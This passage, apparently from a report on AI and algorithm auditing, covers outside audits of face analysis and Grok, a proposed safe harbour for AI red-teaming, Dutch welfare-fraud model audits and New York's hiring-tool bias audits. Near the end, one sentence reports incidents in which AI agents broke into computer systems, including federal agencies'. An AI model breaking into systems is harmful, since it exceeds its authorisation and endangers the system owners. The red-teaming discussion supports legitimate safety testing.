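Uninvited auditors don't need to negotiate a contract, agree on a scope or wait for a company to approve their report, but their audits can still take months. Gender Shades took about nine months from testing to publication because the researchers had to build a test, write it up for an academic conference and give the companies notice. AI Forensics took only three days from collecting Grok's images to publishing its findings because the images were already public. It could not have counted images that users made privately in the app, and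 most chatbots don't post their answers publicly.

These auditors are independent of the companies they audit, though they may have other ties. Foundations fund AI Forensics. Fontana and colleagues had a Dutch public grant and an unrestricted gift from Google, which competes with xAI. This funding doesn't discredit the findings, but readers should know about it and about Gebru's job at Microsoft.

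With only black-box access, Buolamwini and Gebru could show that the face-analysis products worked badly for darker-skinned women, but not why. They suggested that the training photographs were the cause, and IBM and Microsoft later hinted at the same explanation but did not reveal what they had changed. IBM then built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photos, without the consent of the people in them. An auditor with access to training records could have confirmed the cause and might have objected to how IBM collected the new photographs.

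Outsiders also can't stop a company from changing the system they are auditing. IBM was replacing its product as Gender Shades appeared, and X changed Grok twice in a week. The only penalty outsiders can impose is publicity, which worked best on companies that were competing for the same customers and feared looking worse than their rivals.

### Account bans and the proposed safe harbour

A company can punish an uninvited auditor by closing the auditor's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the testing that reveals dangerous flaws, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its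 image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures.

Researchers also risk lawsuits, because US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get around the technical locks on copyrighted works. Several AI companies had already promised not to pursue well-meaning researchers, but mostly for research on traditional security problems such as account break-ins. These promises didn't clearly cover testing for bias or abusive images, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

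Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and respecting users' privacy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least offer a fair appeal. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers to keep companies from picking only friendly ones.

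Criminals might pose as researchers to gain this protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that it would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, so anyone who misused a model would still be liable. A company can waive its own right to sue, but only governments could protect researchers from criminal prosecution. This limits the proposal in cases like Grok, because in some countries it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test.

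OpenAI extended its promise to cover academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, but Longpre and colleagues thought the promise's scope was still unclear.

### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw must also decide whom to tell. In *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Stanford HAI's account of a workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted AI with software security, which has settled rules about whom to notify and when. When he found flaws in AI, he simply wrote a paper and posted it online. If many companies build products on one model, telling only its developer may leave those companies exposed.

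Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed a system of "coordinated flaw disclosure", modelled on the one for software. It would include automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes about them. Such a process might have helped Amazon and its auditors, who argued through blog posts. Neither the safe harbour nor flaw reporting had become routine by 2026, when *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still described auditors as lacking protections and shared standards.

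### Access to platform data in the EU

European researchers have a legal right to some platform data, which goes further than a promise not to sue. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give qualifying researchers data that is already public on the platform. The researchers must be studying "systemic risks", which include illegal content and gender-based violence. The same platforms must also undergo yearly audits.

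X rejected a June 2025 request from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch to study tools for undressing people in photos, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*. X said the group had not shown a connection to systemic risks in the EU, the same wording it had used to reject many other researchers. Apple and Google gave access to data from their app stores fairly readily, while Meta attached burdensome conditions.

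Fontana and colleagues asked X for data on Grok in late 2025, and X refused them too. They then set up ten accounts to collect Grok's public replies, and they acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Their university's ethics board approved the study, but its approval would not have stopped X from closing the accounts.

At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several offences, including failing to give researchers public data. Both refusals date from 2025, so they do not show whether the fine changed X's behaviour. Even if X had complied fully, much of Grok would have remained inaccessible to researchers. According to AI Forensics, in January 2026 the Act did not cover Grok's separate website and app, where the most explicit images were.

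## Dutch audits of government algorithms

Public audit offices report to elected politicians and, unlike researchers who test a company's product without permission, can demand records from the government bodies they examine. In the Netherlands, the national audit office and Rotterdam's city audit office both published reports on algorithms in 2021, the year a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the government.

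Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the benefits system, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. From April 2013, officials used a risk model to pick which benefit applications staff should check by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, and officials stopped using the model that July. Officials also selected parents in other ways, so it is unclear how much the model contributed to the false accusations.

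### The national audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which audits the national government, published a framework for judging algorithms in January 2021 because the government did not have one (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). Sixteen months later, the Court reported on nine algorithms in *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022).

The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security, and includes ethical questions in each. For example, auditors ask whether an agency has checked its algorithm for bias and who can change the code. The Court drew these questions from existing laws and standards.

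The Court chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to be badly managed. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex technology. Because the Court favored algorithms likely to have problems, its results are weak evidence of how common problems are across government algorithms.

Each agency explained how it limited each risk and supplied documents as proof. At least two auditors rated the answers, and the agency could then comment and send more evidence. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one of the most important points.

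| What the algorithm helped to do | User | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match traffic offences to vehicle owners | Fine-collection agency | Passed |
| Judge medical fitness to drive | Driver-testing office | Passed |
| Alert local authorities to possible errors in welfare payments | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Passed |
| Award housing benefit | Tax authority's benefits department | Failed, mainly on IT security |
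| Assess state pension claims | Social Insurance Bank | Failed, mainly on IT security |
| Assess businesses' claims for Covid aid | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Failed, mainly on IT security |
| Predict where and when crime is likely | Police | Failed on several counts |
| Check the quality of passport photos | National Office for Identity Data | Failed on several counts |
| Find out whether a migrant is already registered | Justice ministry's migration directorate | Failed on several counts |

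The three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and the two complex ones, for crime prediction and passport photos, failed. None of the six agencies whose algorithms failed could tell whether only authorized staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

The identity office had outsourced its photo checker without clear agreements about how it should work. It did not know which features the software used, so it could not tell whether the software rejected photos of some nationalities more often. The police had not checked whether their system, CAS, was biased by the past crime data it learned from. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others, its predictions could keep sending them back there.

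The Court's auditors saw most of the models, but they examined each agency's safeguards and did not test whether the algorithm treated groups differently. Gender Shades, by contrast, measured error rates without seeing how the companies managed their software. A pass from the Court therefore means that an agency had reasonable safeguards, and a fail means that harm was possible, but neither result shows how often the algorithm was wrong.

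### How ministers and agencies responded

In response to the draft findings, the state secretary for digitisation asked senior IT and privacy officials in the departments whether they could responsibly keep using the six algorithms while they fixed the problems. As she explained in Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), their answers satisfied her, and all six stayed in use. Her decision therefore relied on the departments' own assurances, even though an outside auditor had just failed all six algorithms.

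Several agencies rejected some of the conclusions of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying and urged the responsible minister to step in.

In June 2022, answering written questions from members of parliament, the justice minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the auditors could not say whether CAS discriminated, because they had not examined it deeply enough. The minister had nonetheless asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks. In a later answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister objected that the Court had judged CAS by the EU's general data protection law, when a separate Dutch law governs police data. This was a fair challenge to the Court's criticism that the police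 had not assessed the privacy risks, but a weaker answer to the criticism that they had not looked for bias.

The police later dropped CAS. The audit may have contributed to that decision, but the order of events alone does not prove it. Parliament took up the matter only after the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly dropped the system, and the justice minister answered questions about it in March 2026 (Van Weel, 2026).

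In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its 2026 audit of the justice ministry, the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) returned to the police and examined iTrechter, which searches data from sources such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. The police at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks. For instance, a prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had again not done a privacy assessment, which the Court said the law required. They also did not record what happened after each alert, so nobody could work out how often the alerts were useful.

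### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model calculated a risk score from 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, Dutch skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. According to Lighthouse Reports, the investigations ranged from checks of bank statements to home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

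Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, examined the model as part of a wider study, *Gekleurde technologie*, published in April 2021. It found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and that nobody had final responsibility for them. People called in for an investigation had no way to find out what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that the model might be biased, for example because low literacy could stand in for a migrant background. The city had never evaluated whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

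The city's executive accepted all six recommendations. Days after publication, FNV en Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, urged the city council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. When members of the national parliament asked about the report, state secretary Knops (2021) replied that Rotterdam was primarily responsible for responding to it. In July, Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) set out plans for an algorithm expert, an advisory board and impact assessments.

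Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, but accounts of the reason differ. PS News (2023) attributes the decision to the auditors' criticism. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the model's inputs four times and gave up when its own tests still showed bias. These explanations are compatible, since a city official said in an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund that the city had tried to remove stand-ins for ethnicity after the audit but that some remained. Other accounts, including *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes), say the city dropped the model in 2023 after the Lighthouse investigation, but Lighthouse itself reports that the model had been out of use since 2021.

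### Reconstructing the Rotterdam model

The journalists measured the bias that the audit office had warned was possible. They spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe how similar systems worked. Rotterdam was the only city to give them the code and, eventually, the finished model. It refused to release the training data, but then accidentally included it in the files underlying charts it sent them. The journalists kept the records, which did not include names, and said they would delete them after publication.

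Because they had the model on their own computers, they could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. To isolate the effect of sex, for example, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The profile of a struggling migrant mother, which combined several such traits, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as its opposite.

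The model was also only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random, according to the city's internal documents. Age affected the score more than any other factor, but the training data included just 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

The journalists did not know which people in the data had actually broken the rules, so they could not compare the model's error rates for different groups. Some of the differences in scores might reflect real differences in rule-breaking, or past investigators' habit of looking harder at certain people. The city should still have checked whether the model flagged some groups too often. Its code already included a test for this, which the city confirmed it had not used.

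At the council's request, the audit office examined the city's algorithms again and reported in May 2024. Its criticism was much milder this time, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. In April 2025, the city put a proposal to the council on the values that should guide the city's use of algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to find problems with its model before it could do harm. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would take over caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications and pick out those that needed investigation. More than half of the city's existing investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and hoped this would save €2.4 million a year.

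The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out sex, nationality and age. The designers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual facts. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn the investigators' prejudices.

Before the city could test for bias, it had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports later used figures for the city's first model to show how much depended on that choice.

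| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the measure in the third row, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. A model generally cannot treat groups equally on all four measures if one group's applications need investigating more often. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it considered unnecessary investigations a burden that each group should bear equally.

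By that measure, the first model was clearly biased. In tests on applications from 2021 and 2022, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. These tests did not affect the applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases during training. This removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the one between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not looked at.

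### What welfare recipients said

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte about Smart Check, and all of them approved it. City staff first presented the project in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on welfare and includes some of them. Its members persuaded staff to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age, but they still opposed the project.

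In March 2022, the committee called for an end to the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's first bias results came two months later, but they could not have settled this objection, because even an unbiased model would have scored every applicant.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that even if the repaired model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally overall, it could still treat smaller groups, such as migrant women, unequally. Testing every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical because the groups get too small.

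The committee could advise but not veto. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years. One council member, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than before, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. One likely reason is that more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. A stricter threshold could have reduced the flags.

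The bias was harder to explain because it had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Because there were so few applications, chance could explain part of these differences. But the project's manager, who wanted another year to improve the model, conceded that the city could not definitely say it was not discriminating.

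In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Supporters of Smart Check object that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times. The Court of Audit had also warned in 2022 that switching off an algorithm can mean more manual work and fewer warnings of misuse. These concerns are good reasons to audit human decisions too, but they do not show that Smart Check was ready.

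Most of these tests were first-party audits, but outsiders could check them because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This arrangement could work for other public bodies, but it requires trust, since the city could have altered the results. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

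### What gave the audits force, and what came late

The audit offices did not need repeat business from the agencies they examined, so they lacked the motive for leniency that the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove. The law gave them access, and they published their findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit sent its report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), to both houses of parliament on the day it was published.

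The auditors could not order anyone to stop using an algorithm. Their influence depended on politicians who had to answer for the results in public, and this worked better in the cities than nationally. Rotterdam and Amsterdam each halted a model, while the national government kept using all six algorithms that had failed their audits.

Most of the findings also came years after the systems went into use.

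| System | In use from | Finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits risk model | April 2013 | Data protection authority, 2020 | About 7 years |
| Covid aid model | 2020 at the earliest | Court of Audit, May 2022 | 2 years or so at most |
| Rotterdam's model | 2017 | City audit office, April 2021 | About 4 years |
| Rotterdam's model | 2017 | Lighthouse Reports, 2023 | About 6 years |
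| Smart Check | June 2023 | City's own pilot, by November 2023 | Under 6 months |

Rotterdam's model selected about 1,000 recipients a year for investigation, making roughly 4,000 selections before the city suspended it. The audit could have come much earlier, because its main criticisms were of missing records and unclear responsibilities, which auditors could have found without data on results. Van Schie and colleagues argue that even the bias could have been foreseen before launch from the categories the model used.

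### The algorithm register and the data protection authority

Audit offices and journalists can examine an algorithm only if they know it exists. The Dutch government therefore runs a public register of algorithms. The entry for CAS on Overheid.nl, for example, gives the system's legal basis, the data it uses and the type of impact assessment the police carried out.

The register has been far from complete. In October 2024, the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the national government was using or had tried out, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5% were in the register, and the government had not properly assessed the risks of about half. Many of the 433 were experiments, but 120 were in regular use. Even if every registered system was among those 120, more than 80% of the 120 were missing from the register.

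The data protection authority supervises how public bodies use personal data, including in algorithms. In July 2024 it warned that agencies were still widely using ill-considered algorithms that discriminated (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). It has set out five safeguards for automated risk selection. The NPD, a network of public service agencies, commissioned a study that started from those safeguards. By June 2026 the network had accepted the study's recommendations but insisted that its members could not do without automated risk selection.

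## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires private employers to hire their own auditors if they use certain software to screen job applicants, whereas the Dutch audit offices chose which government algorithms to examine. The city council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Few employers have published an audit, largely because each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

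### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output about an applicant, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Early screening counts, even if people make the final choice.

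The employer, not the vendor that built the software, must get the audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city has power over employers within its borders, while most vendors are based elsewhere. A vendor may still arrange an audit for its customers to share.

An auditor counts as independent if they did not help to build, sell or use the tool, do not work for the employer or vendor, and have no significant financial interest in either. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the department does not approve auditors. California has since passed a law to create a register of auditors. In New York, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and the definition of independence does not exclude a firm that hopes to be hired again next year. Auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of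 interest.

Employers may not use a tool if its last audit is more than a year old. They must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of their website, including its date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date they began using the tool. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but employers don't have to offer one.

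The New York City Administrative Code sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without an audit is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, although fines for missing notices could add to this.

### The impact ratio

Auditors must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, of different races or ethnicities, and of each combination of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio:

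impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or about 0.67.

US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not a legal test of discrimination. In the example, the tool would have needed to select 48 of the 200 women to reach 0.8.

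Local Law 144 sets no passing score. One of the sample audits in the department's rules contains a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could post it and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, but the audit triggers no action under them.

The ratio also leaves out much of what makes a hiring tool fair or useful. A low ratio can be lawful if the tool measures something the job requires, but auditors do not have to check whether it does. They do not have to check accuracy either, and a tool that picked applicants by lottery would tend to score close to 1.0 for every large group. Groves (2024) points out in *Code & conduct* that the required audit also does not cover age or disability.

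The ratio is unstable for small groups. In another of the department's sample audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures but hides how the tool treats the smallest groups.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity among the applicants who advance. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 10 scorers and nine are men, 1% of the women and 9% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.11. The law does not require the auditor to report that second ratio.

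Combining data from several employers can also hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men at one employer, a ratio of 0.6, and 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men at the others. The combined ratio is 0.96, and the first employer may post it as its own audit result.

### The search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as job seekers might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any errors.

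| | Employers searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops, warehouses or restaurants.

The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law by failing to post an audit. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have decided that theirs was not covered. Others may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students didn't look. Employers can also send the notice by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

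Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

The law's supporters hoped that applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools. This was unlikely to work if trained students struggled to find the audits. Even an applicant who found one would not know whether human recruiters were more biased than the tool, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for their recruiters.

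### What the published audits contained

A larger collection of audits shows how much auditors could leave out while still following the rules. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours gathering 44 reports containing 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a single low ratio puts an audit among the 53%, and the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each on average. The later study also covered another year of audits.

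Many of these ratios are unreliable because applicants often do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits were missing some of this information. To test how much this mattered, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each group's ratio as if all the unidentified applicants belonged to that group. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

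Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, so such an audit does not test the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old version could no longer compare the two. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a yearly audit of any tool still in use.

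### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked on these audits or knew how the city had drafted the law. Some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules, and several auditors declined to take part.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only prepared clients for an audit, while others carried out audits, advised clients on fixing problems or certified audits by other firms. Several saw no conflict in advising the companies they audited, while others thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict. Two said that wider consulting paid better than audits. The US law that followed Enron's collapse bars financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services, but New York's definition of independence doesn't mention such services. Some employers had another of their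 departments do the audit, although the rules bar anyone who works for the employer from being the auditor.

Auditors found the calculation easy but had trouble getting the data. Vendors often held the records and resisted sharing them, citing trade secrets, and the law gave auditors no right to demand them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, similarly note that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the department forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Another interviewee said a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that would make a client look good.

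Auditors also told the researchers that many, possibly most, hiring tools fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Auditors have a commercial reason to say that tools need auditing, but not to report that clients hide the results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

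### How employers' discretion weakened the law

Whether a tool needs an audit depends on how much weight the employer gives its output, which outsiders cannot see. An employer that treats the software's score as its most important factor needs an audit, but another employer using the same software can say that its recruiters give other information equal weight. Civil society groups had warned during drafting that employers would use the phrase "substantially assist" to exempt themselves. Vendors lobbied for narrower definitions, and Groves and colleagues conclude that the final wording let most companies consider their tools exempt.

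This discretion affects every later step. The city has no list of the employers that should have posted an audit, so it cannot check for missing audits. It relies heavily on complaints, and it asks people who complain to name the tool and describe any notice they received. But applicants are unlikely to know that a tool was used if the employer didn't tell them.

Employers with bad results also have a financial reason to stay silent. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," one interviewee with experience at a vendor told Groves, because a low ratio could be grounds for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which a company paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim over software that rejected older applicants. To use invented probabilities, if staying silent carries a 1% chance of the maximum yearly fine of $547,500, and publishing a low ratio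 raises the chance of a $365,000 settlement by 5 percentage points, then silence costs $5,475 on average and publishing costs $18,250. Publishing becomes cheaper only if the chance of the fine rises above about 3.3%.

The low ratios in the later collection show that some employers published bad results despite the risk of lawsuits. But nobody can calculate how many bad results remain unpublished without knowing how many employers the law covers, so the published audits cannot show whether hiring tools in New York are becoming fairer.

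### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one.

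The comparison was rather like a backcheck, but it tested the regulator instead of the private auditors. The 17 instances were only potential violations, and some employers might have been able to show that their tools were exempt. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the department was not looking carefully. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the department struggled most when employers had disclosed nothing. That is to be expected when the law lets employers decide whether it covers them.

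The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The department promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells audits under this law, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

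### Developments in 2026

In August 2026, despite the city's promises, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still citing the Comptroller's findings of significant gaps in enforcement. They contrast New York's law with changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. Illinois now requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and expressly prohibits using it to discriminate.

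The city council has since turned to the wider risks of AI. On 5 October 2026 it questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google at a public hearing, according to the NYC Public Advocate (2026), an elected city official. The hearing lasted about ten hours and had 106 speakers (BetaNYC, *NYC Council hearing transcripts*). Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, links the hearing to a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into computer systems, including those of federal agencies.

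In written testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) opposed much of a package of ten bills, objecting that several would hold companies to standards that nobody had yet defined. He asked for precise definitions and clear public standards before enforcement begins. The hiring law's record supports the case for precision, but its imprecise definition mostly helped businesses, because it let them exempt themselves.

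### A first market and a public record

The law's defenders can point out that it created a market for bias audits, in which Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms. It also created a common measure for those firms to use, which several interviewees welcomed. One compared the law to the first pancake in a batch, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

Some employers also changed their behaviour. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the process had made clients document their AI systems and think about how to use them responsibly. Wright and colleagues consider this the law's most promising effect, since an employer that has to measure a tool may decide it doesn't need one. If the employer goes back to human recruiters, however, the law provides no way to find out whether hiring has become more or less fair.

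New York's law also put figures for more than 100 audits online, whereas few respondents to the 2022 survey of AI auditors had linked to any results. Researchers could use these figures to expose weaknesses in the audits. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, rather than the city, collected the figures and saved copies before employers could overwrite them.

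Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. A central collection would make audits easier to find, but it would still omit employers that consider themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues would therefore extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. They would also consider a minimum impact ratio. With a minimum, a bad audit result would have consequences, but employers would also have a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. The city would therefore need to check the auditors' work too.

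## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which services need an audit and publishes the list, whereas New York lets employers decide whether its hiring law applies to them. Each listed platform and search engine must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it meets its duties, which range from answering reports of illegal content to reducing risks to elections and children. Platforms have published two full rounds of audits since late 2024, and the third began to appear in November 2026.

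### Which services need an audit

The Commission can designate a service that about 10% of the EU's population, or 45 million people, use each month. Designated services include those from Meta, Google, TikTok, X, AliExpress, Booking.com and Pornhub, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

These companies rely on AI to run their services. Recommender systems choose which posts or products each user sees, moderation systems look for content to remove or label, and advertising systems match ads to people. TikTok, for example, labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The audits also cover matters that have little to do with AI, such as whether a platform's terms are available in every EU language.

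On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Act. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

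A new service's audited period starts four months after designation. The auditor then has up to a year to finish, and the company has another three months to publish the report. The public may therefore not see ChatGPT's first audit until the end of March 2028, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it was using when the audited period began.

### Choosing, paying and informing the auditor

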